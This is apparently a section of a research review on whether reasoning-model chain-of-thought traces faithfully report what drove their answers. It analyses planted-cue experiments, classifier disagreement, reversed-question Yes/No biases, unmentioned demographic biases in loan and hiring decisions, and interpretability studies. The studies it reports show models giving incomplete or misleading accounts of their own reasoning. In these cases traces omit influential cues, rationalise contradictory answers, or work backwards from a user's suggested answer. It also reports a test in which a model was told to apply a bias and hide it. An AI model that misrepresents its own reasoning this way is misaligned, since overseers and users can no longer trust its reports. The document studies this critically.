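Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether the model did its own analysis. Li and colleagues used activations to study a related question in a DeepSeek model that had switched to an answer endorsed by an expert. About 73% of the traces they selected mentioned the expert, and they wanted to check whether those mentions described how the endorsement had affected the answer. They copied activations from the run without the endorsement into the run with it, looking for a place where this would restore the original answer. None of their seven tests found a compact site that controlled the switch, so they could not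 check the mentions.

The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models for acknowledgement under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90.

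The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of cues, which matters for the claim that omissions are selective. Sycophancy is the most often acknowledged of the five cues in the pipeline's results but fourth in Sonnet's, so any claim about its position depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Under both classifiers, however, the models acknowledged unethical cues more often than grader cues, and both of these more often than consistency and metadata cues.

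### What an unmentioned cue shows

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace may be merely incomplete even when the classifier is right that it doesn't mention the cue. Their reason is that the cue may have shaped the written steps, which then produced the answer.

The paper's best evidence comes from the mediation analysis, which covered only traces that did not mention the cue. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata cue, and usually smaller with the black squares. One larger model, Qwen3-32B, was an exception because its indirect effect was negative with the metadata cue, meaning that the new trace made the cued answer less likely.

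The cue's content also seems to be active while the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into word predictions. In traces that never mentioned the professor, words from the cue sometimes appeared among the top five predictions, often near "answer", near words like "however", or at the start of a numbered step. They examined these positions because cue words appeared there, so we can't infer from this result how often this happens or whether it affects the answer.

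They also gave two other tests to traces that had failed the acknowledgement test. The first replaced the trace with three dots, and the results varied widely. The answer changed in none of 188 cases for Llama 3.3 70B with the metadata cue on one set of questions, but in 47 of 65 for Qwen3-32B with the squares on another. The second test trains the model to unlearn one written step at a time, and a trace passes if unlearning at least one step changes the model's answer when it responds without writing a trace. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama 3.2 3B passed, but none of Gemma 3 4B's 83 traces did on one set of questions with the professor cue.

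These tests corroborate each other less than they may seem to. A trace passes the dots test if the answer changes when its text is removed, but it is eligible for the unlearning test only if the answer stays the same without it, so few traces could pass both. Neither test checks whether the trace mentions the cue, so a trace can pass and still omit the reason the model switched its answer.

The resampling results are weaker support for the objection. If a model mentions a cue at any fixed rate, the chance of at least one mention rises with more samples, as in the arithmetic for the professor cue. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the flat curves for metadata and squares show that cues differ in kind, and that the model cannot put some of them into its trace at all. But for Qwen3-32B the curve rose with all three cues, so this division does not hold in every model. A user also normally sees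 only one trace, so a mention in another sample doesn't help them.

The mediation results are harder to dismiss, but they do not rule out post-hoc rationalisation. Lanham and colleagues observed that traces almost always contain the answer in their last steps. A trace that ends in B will push a model toward B, whatever led the model to write it. If the cue biases the model toward B before it starts writing, and the model then writes an argument for B, that argument has an indirect effect on the answer even though it is a rationalisation.

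nostalgebraist makes a more general point with causal diagrams. On this account, tests of faithfulness mostly check whether the answer depends on the trace alone:

question → trace → answer

A trace can be accurate without fitting this diagram. On an easy question, the model may work out the answer internally, then report the same reasoning in both the trace and the answer:

trace ← internal reasoning → answer

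Here the trace describes the reasoning correctly, but deleting or editing it would not change the answer. A trace can also mislead when the answer does depend on it, as in the first diagram. For example, it might contain an open argument for A on one ground while its wording carries a hidden argument on another. Dependence on the trace is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. nostalgebraist adds that people also leave out many factors behind their decisions, and that we do not usually dismiss their explanations because of it.

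Both objections show that an unmentioned cue does not prove the written steps had no effect on the answer. They are weaker against the claim that the trace misrepresents what caused the answer. The 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* treats Turpin and colleagues' result with reordered answer options as a violation of both causality and completeness. The causality violation now looks doubtful, since the written argument for (A) may well have helped produce that answer, but the trace is still incomplete because it omits the cue.

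In the oil-spill example, someone reading only the biased trace would think GPT-3.5 chose B because of what oil does to nutrients, and would wrongly expect the same choice without the bias. If a cue changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace omits a cause that a reader would need to predict the model's behavior. The omission does not show that the stated steps had no effect or that the model was concealing anything.

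### Switches that the cue did not cause

That conclusion assumes that the cue changed the answer. Researchers usually infer this from the switch, but some answers would have switched anyway, because sampling is random and even a meaningless change to a prompt can alter a close decision.

Suppose a model switches to a particular wrong answer in 4% of runs without any cue, and in 12% when a cue suggests that answer. In 1,000 runs with the cue, the model switches 120 times, and the cue causes 80 of those switches. If the traces omit the cue in 20 of those 80, the true omission rate is 25%. The cue did not influence the other 40 switches, which happened by chance. Suppose their traces never mention it. Researchers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they count 60 omissions among 120 switches and report an omission rate of 50%.

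In general, if chance switches never mention the cue,

measured rate = true rate + (1 − true rate) × (chance switches / all switches)

The error grows as the cue gets weaker, because chance then accounts for a larger share of the switches. With the same true rate of 25% and the same 4% of chance switches, the results are:

| Runs that switch with the cue | Share of switches due to chance | Measured omission rate |
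|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 12% | 33% | 50% |
| 24% | 17% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 7% | 30% |

The true rate is the same in the first and last rows, but a researcher who compared them might conclude that models hide weak influences and disclose strong ones.

The measured omission rate can also be too low, if models mention the cue more often when they switch answers by chance than when the cue causes the switch. Models often mention a professor's suggestion in passing, and when this happens in the trace of a chance switch, it counts as disclosing an influence that did not exist.

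This problem probably affects some of the published rates. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the black squares changed 69 to 95 of each model's answers on one set of 2,376 science questions (3% to 4%), and no trace acknowledged the squares. If a meaningless change to the prompt would have moved a similar number of answers to the marked options, that 100% omission rate does not measure disclosure.

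Chance has little effect on the results for stronger cues. On the same questions, the metadata cue switched 96% of Gemma 3 4B's answers and the professor cue switched 60%. The judge found no acknowledgement of the cue in 99.6% of the metadata switches and 83% of the professor switches. If the judge's errors were similar for both cues, this difference is better evidence that omissions are selective than any result involving the squares.

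## Which influences on an answer go unmentioned

In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions and checked whether two reasoning models acknowledged the cue when it changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the acknowledgement rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Two models are too few to establish whether other models leave the same influences unmentioned. Young repeated the experiment with the 12 open-weight reasoning models from the classifier comparison, which used the same runs.

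### Six cues in 12 models

Young took 300 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of 12 models answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, Young picked one wrong option at random and made all six cues point to it. A cue counted as an influence if the model chose this option with the cue and a different one without it.

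Five of the cues added text to the prompt: the sycophancy, consistency, metadata, grader and unethical cues from the classifier comparison. The sycophancy cue cited a Stanford professor, and the unethical cue cited a stolen answer key.

The sixth cue moved the target option to position (A) and added no text for a classifier to detect, so Young left it out of the acknowledgement rates. For the other five, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the cue as a reason for its answer.

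| Cue | Runs influenced | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 11% | 35.5% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 34% | 53.9% | 59% |
| Metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 80% |
| Grader | 47% | 77.7% | 83% |
| Unethical | 54% | 79.4% | 84% |

The influence rates follow from Young's counts of influenced runs. (Young's text ranks sycophancy above grader cues for influence, but the counts give the opposite order.)

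The last column roughly corrects for answers that would have switched anyway. The reordering cue moved 186 answers to the target, about 3% of runs. The correction assumes that any change to the prompt moves that many, and that the judge finds no acknowledgement in these chance switches. Subtracting 186 switches from each row raises the rate for consistency cues from 35.5% to 50%, because only 650 answers switched with those cues. The rate for unethical cues, with 3,232 switches, rises by only five points.

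The correction nearly halves the gap between consistency and sycophancy cues, from 18 points to 10, but leaves the order of the five cues unchanged. Some models may choose option (A) unusually often or unusually rarely, so 186 could be too high or too low. Still, chance switching seems unlikely to explain why consistency cues rank last with this judge.

### Social pressure and rule-breaking

Young sees two groups in this order. The cues that apply social pressure (sycophancy and consistency) have the lowest rates, and those that involve breaking rules (grader and unethical) have the highest. Young suggests that admitting deference to an expert may conflict with training toward independent judgement, while training to flag ethical violations may lead models to discuss a stolen answer openly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is much weaker than it looks in the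 table.

One reason is that Young found the pattern after a different prediction had failed. Young had predicted that models would disclose "subtle" cues (metadata, grader and reordering) less often than "overt" ones (sycophancy, consistency and unethical). Young calls this prediction partly supported because consistency cues were disclosed least often, but consistency was in the group that models were supposed to disclose more. If someone had predicted the new pattern in advance, with metadata in the middle, a random order of five cues would have matched it one time in 30. That calculation doesn't apply to a grouping chosen after seeing the results, because many other orders would also have suggested some grouping.

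The pattern also depends on the classifier. Young's second classifier, which accepts a simple mention, found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the runs influenced by the sycophancy cue, more than for any other cue. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) got a similar result with a cruder method, searching the traces and final answers for keywords such as "professor" and "expert". Only 2.4% of the runs influenced by sycophancy cues had no keyword in either place, the lowest share for any cue. The share was about 17% both for consistency, the other social cue, and for the unethical cue, which offers a stolen answer.

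The keyword method has its own bias. It counts "consistent" as an acknowledgement of the consistency cue and "evaluation" as one of the grader cue, but both words are common in ordinary reasoning. The word "professor" is less common, at least in answers to science questions, so the high rate for sycophancy is probably real. Taken together, the three measurements most likely mean that models nearly always mention the professor, but in about half the cases present the answer as their own conclusion and leave out the professor's role in the decision.

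Each category also had only one wording, so the claim about social pressure rests on two sentences. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested seven wordings on commercial and open-weight models, with about 110 trials for each. When the prompt included a statement that a user who was usually right believed in an answer, the models chose that answer in 45.5% of trials and mentioned the cue in 43.6%. When the cue was a textbook, they mentioned it in 71.8%. Young's professor cue could belong with either, since it combines a person's opinion with expertise.

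Mehta's percentages cover all trials, including those in which the cue didn't change the answer, so they aren't omission rates. A model that called the textbook wrong and then ignored it would count as acknowledging the cue. The difference between the percentages for the user and the textbook could therefore reflect how often models openly rejected each source.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and in the main experiment 99.4% said yes. Mehta concludes that models see the hint and choose not to report it. But the follow-up question told them what to look for, and the original prompt was still in the conversation, so they could have found the hint only then. Models also report hints too readily when told to look for them. When instructed to check for hints before answering, they acknowledged every real one but also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials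 that contained none.

Acknowledgement may also depend on whether the cue helps or harms. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Every cue in Young's and Mehta's experiments pointed to a wrong answer, so models may acknowledge cues that point to the right answer less often than those experiments found. One explanation for part of the difference is that a helpful hint agrees with what the model can work out by itself, so in many cases it may have had no influence to disclose.

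The size of the gap between cues also varies by model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged grader cues in 96.4% of influenced runs and sycophancy cues in 24.2%, a difference of 72 points, compared with 24 in the pooled results. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest overall acknowledgment rate, 84.9%, but acknowledged consistency cues only 16.7% of the time. Consistency cues influenced an average of about 54 runs per model, so rates for single models are uncertain.

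The low acknowledgment rate for consistency cues is the most robust part of the pattern. These cues rank last with the Sonnet classifier, second to last with the other classifier, and tied with unethical cues for last among the text cues in the keyword search. Models that follow an answer they supposedly gave before seem to mostly avoid giving that as the reason, or at least are bad at it. Whether this extends to social pressure in general is an open question.

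### Differences between models

Acknowledgement rates vary even more across models than across cues. With Sonnet as the judge, they ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. With the second classifier, Seed-1.6-Flash is still last, at 37.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is second, at 97.6%.

Young tested whether size explains the differences by fitting a straight line to the models' acknowledgement rates, using the logarithm of their active parameters, the part of the network that a model uses for each token. The quality of such a fit is usually reported as R²:

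R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 when the line predicts every rate exactly and 0 when it does no better than the average. Young's value is 0.07, so model size accounts for only 7% of the variation in the rates. ByteDance has not disclosed the size of Seed-1.6-Flash, but the other 11 models alone give the same value.

An R² of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. With 11 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.75, so the data rule out a very strong correlation with model size but not a moderate one.

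Knowing a model's family doesn't help much to predict its rate either. The two DeepSeek models differ by 15 points, the two Qwen models by 12, and the two OLMo models by 24. Young points out that the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models have higher rates than the older ones and concludes that training and family predict faithfulness better than size. But the R² covers only size, so it cannot support a comparison with family. Which OLMo model has the higher rate also depends on the classifier. It is the 32-billion-parameter model under Sonnet (81.0% against 56.9%) but the 7-billion-parameter model under the second classifier (80.2% against 71.9%).

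Young reports that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful traces tend to be longer, but Young saw no consistent relationship between length and acknowledgement. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces (median 3,818 tokens) and ranked tenth for acknowledgement, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote the second-shortest (median 951) and ranked second. These comparisons are between models, so a given model's unfaithful traces could still be longer than its faithful ones.

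DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate in Young's was 74.8%, 36 points higher than what Chen and colleagues reported. Young offers three explanations. First, Young's cues were more explicit: the professor had credentials, the grader cue was in plain English instead of Python code, and the unethical cue included an instruction to use the information. Second, the provider may have updated the model between the studies. Third, Sonnet may have applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. This third explanation could account for much of the difference, since changing the classifier moved DeepSeek-R1's rate by 20 points on the same traces.

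The mix of cues also affects the disclosure rate. Young's overall rate pools all influenced runs, so it gives the most weight to the cues that change the most answers, which are the ones models disclose most often. Weighting the five cues equally would lower the overall rate for the 12 models from 69.7% to 63.3%. Two experiments with different mixes of cues could therefore report different rates for the same model, even if it treats each cue the same way in both.

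No experiment has isolated any of these explanations by changing one factor at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Whatever the explanation, someone who expected DeepSeek-R1 to acknowledge 39% of cues in a new experiment would have been off by more than 33 percentage points.

### What reaches the final answer

Users often see only the final answer, where the cue is much less likely to appear than in the reasoning trace. In Young's keyword search, 55.4% of 10,506 influenced runs had a keyword in the trace but not in the answer. Another 32.4% had one in both, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% in the answer alone. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces contained a keyword but none of the 819 answers did.

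How often the answer omits a cue mentioned in the trace also depends on the type of cue. With sycophancy cues, 58.8% of runs had a keyword in both the trace and the answer. A keyword appeared only in the trace in 72.2% of runs with consistency cues and 62.7% of runs with unethical cues. A reader who saw only the answers would often learn about the professor, but seldom about the supposed earlier answer.

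Young presents this as a training artifact rather than intentional deception. If developers reward only correct answers, models may learn to leave the cue out of the answer, where it could look suspicious, and keep it in the trace, where it is useful. A simpler explanation may be the prompt, which, as Young describes it, asked the model to select exactly one of four options. A model that replied with a letter and a sentence of justification had little room to discuss where its answer came from, and models differ in how much they write. The result is a good reason to monitor the trace as well as the answer, but it doesn't show that models suppress anything.

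### A lean toward Yes or No

Researchers who plant a cue can only learn about influences they thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues used reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", to expose an influence they had not planted, the model's tendency to favor Yes or No on a given type of question.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. In the version published at ICML 2026, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 6.54%. Reasoning models had much lower rates. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs.

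Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell because the researchers removed ambiguous questions. In each of five rounds, they inspected several dozen questions per category and tightened the filter. If a question has two reasonable readings, a model can answer No to both versions without contradicting itself, so many of the pairs in the earlier counts were probably not real contradictions.

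They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs, or around 97, are still ambiguous. Ambiguity could in principle account for all 18 of DeepSeek-R1's pairs (0.37%) and for the even lower rates of the other two reasoning models, but not for GPT-4o-mini's 652 pairs. The results are therefore strong evidence of hidden leanings in some older models and weak evidence of them in the best ones.

In their traces, the models justify the contradictory answers in two main ways. They may change the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two versions, or keep the facts and change the argument, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of these pairs involved changed facts alone, and 18% involved a changed argument alone. The pairs in which only the argument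 changed are more telling, because differences in what the model recalled cannot explain them. These proportions are approximate, since a language model sorted the pairs and its labels matched other ratings only moderately well.

Two further checks make misunderstanding a less likely cause. In the first, the researchers compared locations by latitude only if their longitudes were nearly identical, and vice versa, which makes "south of" hard to misread. The main findings persisted in six models. In the second, they let the models answer "N/A", which lowered the rate slightly for most models, but not to zero.

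Models that decline to answer can look more faithful than they are. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The model left at least one response undecided on 27.1% of questions with the small budget and 6.5% with the large one, so part of the low rate with the small budget came from not committing to an answer. The longer traces often ended with made-up reasons for a definite answer.

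Training models to please users does not fully explain the lean. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pretrained, had a rate of 3.25%, compared with 2.09% for the related Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

### Biases in hiring, loans and admissions

A preference for Yes or No is harmless in most settings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned influences on decisions about people. Seven models decided on job applications, loans and student admissions, and an automated procedure searched for features of the applications that changed the decisions.

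A language model first reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It then produces two versions of each application that differ only in that feature, and the model under test decides on both. If the feature makes no difference, the decision should flip about equally often in each direction. A statistical test checks whether one direction is more common, with a stricter threshold when more features are tested. Finally, a judge reads the traces of the flipped decisions. If the model cites the feature as a reason in more than 30% of them, it has disclosed the influence, and the procedure discards the feature.

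In one pair of loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that this was exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, the model approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often. It cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's ethnicity.

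The table gives the number of models, out of seven, in which each unmentioned bias appeared.

| Unmentioned bias | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Favors ethnic or racial minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Favors fluent English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Favors formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Favors minority religions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Favors Spanish speakers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

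Every model had an unmentioned gender bias in at least one task, and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash had one involving race or ethnicity. All of these biases favored women and minorities. A zero in the table often means that the feature had an effect but the models cited it openly.

The search somewhat favored this result, because the prompt asking for candidate features told the language model to look especially for things that should not affect the decision and gave protected attributes as an example. Other influences may be as common and as rarely mentioned, but nobody proposed them. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that features such as female names may correlate with other details in the applications, so the direction of a bias is less certain than its existence.

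The procedure is reasonably reliable at finding unmentioned biases. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and hide it, the procedure caught 34 of 40, and it correctly discarded all 40 biases that they told the model to state openly. It is less consistent with weak effects. In five repetitions of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time, a preference for fluent English four times and a preference for minority applicants twice.

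Chance is a bigger problem here than with planted cues, because the effects are small. They average 3.4 percentage points, while between 5% and 20% of decisions flip. Suppose that 10% of decisions flip, 6.7% in favor of women and 3.3% against. If the 3.3% are due to chance, about as many flips in favor of women should be too, so bias causes only about 34% of all flips. A model that cited gender in exactly those cases would barely exceed the 30% threshold. If the effect were 2 points and 10% of decisions still flipped, the model would cite gender in only 20% of flips, and the procedure would wrongly classify the bias as hidden.

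For many of the published biases, the disclosure rates are so low that random flips hardly affect the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4's 1.7% is far below what full disclosure would produce, even if most of the flips were random. Gemma 3 12B cited language proficiency in 1.0% of flips on the loan task. Some other biases have rates of 10% to 12%, which are compatible with a model that discloses the influence a fair share of the time.

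Whether a model mentions an influence can depend on the task. In the hiring task, English proficiency changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and the models cited it in 79% of traces. They also mentioned other large effects in hiring, such as a 20-point preference for local candidates. In the loan task, the effect of English proficiency was between 2 and 5 points, and the models hardly ever mentioned it.

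Models may disclose strong influences and omit weak ones. Relevance could explain the difference equally well, because fluent English and a nearby address are also normal things to discuss in a hiring decision. Some of this pattern would appear even if models disclosed every influence equally, because answers that flip by chance lower the citation rate most when the effect is small.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race much more often than the other models, in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions decisions compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. In admissions it sometimes cited an applicant's likely ethnicity as a point in their favor, while in loan decisions it noted such details and called them irrelevant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts such a dismissal as a mention. That seems too generous, because a trace that calls ethnicity irrelevant when it did shift the decision is less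 faithful than one that omits it.

The paper also compares QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained to reason with reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. In the loan task, each model had three unmentioned biases. Both favored minority applicants, but only QwQ-32B favored women and only the chat model favored formal writing. QwQ-32B cited 96 of the 99 features that significantly affected its decisions, and the chat model cited 104 of 107, or 97% for each.

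The equal counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a procedure that finds the same bias in only two of five repetitions could easily have returned counts of two for one model and four for the other. The 97% figures are more informative, although many of the features were presumably ordinary financial facts that any loan officer would mention. At least on this task, reasoning training made no visible difference to how often the model mentioned what had influenced its answer.

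### Whether planted cues predict natural omissions

Experiments with planted cues would be much more useful if their results carried over to influences that nobody planted. A direct test would measure how often the same large set of models fails to mention each kind of influence. The existing studies overlap too little for that, since only QwQ-32B appears in both *Lie to Me* and *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

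A small comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 gives opposite rankings in the two experiments. Claude acknowledged planted cues less often than DeepSeek-R1 (25% against 39%), but with extended thinking it had fewer unfaithful pairs when questions were reversed (2 against 18). The two experiments measure different things. The rate of unfaithful pairs is a share of all questions, so it falls when a model leans less toward Yes or No, even if the model never discloses that lean.

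The two Qwen models are better evidence. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. With natural biases, the Qwen reasoning model had no such advantage over the ordinary one. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise and describe a planted cue because it is an explicit outside signal, while a natural bias is embedded in what the model has learned and is harder to put into words. This comparison covers one pair of models on one task, and Chua and Evans did not test that pair, so it raises doubts about whether the advantage extends to natural biases but does not settle the question.

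The contrast between social pressure and rule-breaking doesn't fit the loan results well either. Models acknowledged the stolen answer in 79.4% of the runs it influenced, but Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever cited ethnicity when it affected a loan, even though lenders are not supposed to consider it.

Explicitness may be part of the explanation, because planted cues are spelled out in the text, whereas many natural biases work through hints such as a first name. But the janitor's loan application stated his ethnicity outright. A planted cue also names the answer, so a model that follows it can repeat the cue as its reason. No sentence in the loan application linked ethnicity to approval. The model judged the same income more or less strictly depending on the applicant's ethnicity, and in its trace it presented each judgement as if it followed from the income alone.

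## Which internal computations a model can put into words

Arcuschin and colleagues suggested that a bias from training is harder for a model to put into words than a cue in the prompt. If they are right, divergence might depend on which internal representations the model can express in text. Its traces would then regularly omit any cause that it represents only in a form it cannot express. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, which Barez and colleagues cite as a hidden shortcut, looks like an example.

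### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this sum by circuit tracing in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million units called features in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing. To see what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

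They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped features with similar roles. In the resulting graph, two paths lead to the answer:

- The approximate path goes from features for adding something near 57, through a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, to a feature for a sum near 92.
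- The ones-digit path goes from a feature for adding a number that ends in 9, through a feature for adding 6 and 9 as last digits, to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppressed features in the original model. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the ones digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18, which is what we would expect if separate paths supply the two digits. Suppressing the features for 9 fit this less closely, giving 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

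The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text with no explicit sum. It helped the model predict 1995 as the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. So there is good evidence that the model uses the lookup, even if the graph leaves out much of the rest of the computation.

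When the researchers asked for the sum in one word and then asked how the model had got 95, it described the usual method of carrying. They traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features, so the new wording had not made the model switch to carrying. The model's account is partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9. But in the graph the tens digit comes from an estimate of the sum's size, which the model did not mention.

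Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed, so nothing forced its explanations to match its method.

The model wrote its explanation about carrying after it had answered 95, so the explanation is not a chain of thought and could not have influenced the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used those steps, and the same words might have been true. The example shows that a model can be unable to describe its own method, at least when asked afterwards, but not that a chain of thought would have misdescribed the method.

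### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Another of their cases does involve a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. It can't calculate this cosine directly, but the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. In its chain of thought, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5.

In the graph, the 8 in "0.8" depends on features for the user's 4, for the coming multiplication by 5, and for dividing by 5. Suppressing any of these groups of features in the original model moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model consistently wrote reasoning that arrived at the new one. On a problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

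The trace misrepresents where the 0.8 came from, but the 0.8 probably affected the answer, because the model then multiplied it by 5. Tests that edit the trace, like those of Lanham and colleagues, could therefore count this trace as one the model used.

A boundary between representations a model can report and those it can't explains the addition case better than this one. Dividing 4 by 5 is easy to describe, and the 4 was in the user's message. More likely, the model could have described what it was doing but wrote something else. Lindsey and colleagues can't say why it used the user's answer, because their method doesn't trace attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier parts of the text the model draws on.

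The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is selective. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. All of these came from one model, apart from a variant with a hidden goal. The cases show that both mismatches can happen, but not how often.

### Representations that can become words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues made a broader attempt to find the boundary. They looked for representations that dispose a model to say particular words, whether or not it ends up saying them. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

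Suppose we nudge the activations in a middle layer slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, from which the model computes the probability of each token. It does this at the same position in the text and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each final number moves for a small change in each earlier one. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

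J = average of ∂(final activations at position t′) / ∂(middle-layer activations at position t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a set of activations by J and applying the model's usual conversion to tokens gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Activations can lead to a word in one context for incidental reasons, so the researchers average across contexts to retain the general tendency. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Each token has its own direction in the activations, and combinations of a few of these directions, usually up to 25, form what the researchers call the J-space.

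For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer contains the word "spider", but "spider" appeared in the J-lens reading in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped its direction for that of "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

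The researchers defined the J-space in terms of words, so some connection between the two is guaranteed. A better test starts from representations found without the lens. The researchers recorded the model's activations when it was about to describe a concept, then split the resulting pattern into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials, and in none once the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. At least for these reports, the small J-space part of the representation matters far more than the rest.

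### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it. To see what the model can do without it, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and, while it read a question about the passage, swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then reported that the language was French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But when they told it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence they had planted in the text. The same pattern held across eight passages.

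When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires some estimate of their length in characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and a swap that would have turned any number in the forties into one in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

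What a model can report can therefore change with the task. The same information can be outside the J-space while the model uses it for one task and enter the J-space when a question calls for it. If someone later asks the model to explain an answer, the explanation may rely on information that was not in reportable form when the model produced that answer.

A missing J-lens reading is weak evidence on its own, because the lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token word, and some of its readings make no sense. The swaps help with this problem. In the Spanish passages, the same intervention reliably changed the reports but not the continuation, so it must have affected information about the language. However, the two experiments used only eight and eleven passages, and the main results come from one company's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open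 model, but one example can't show that other models divide their computations in the same way.

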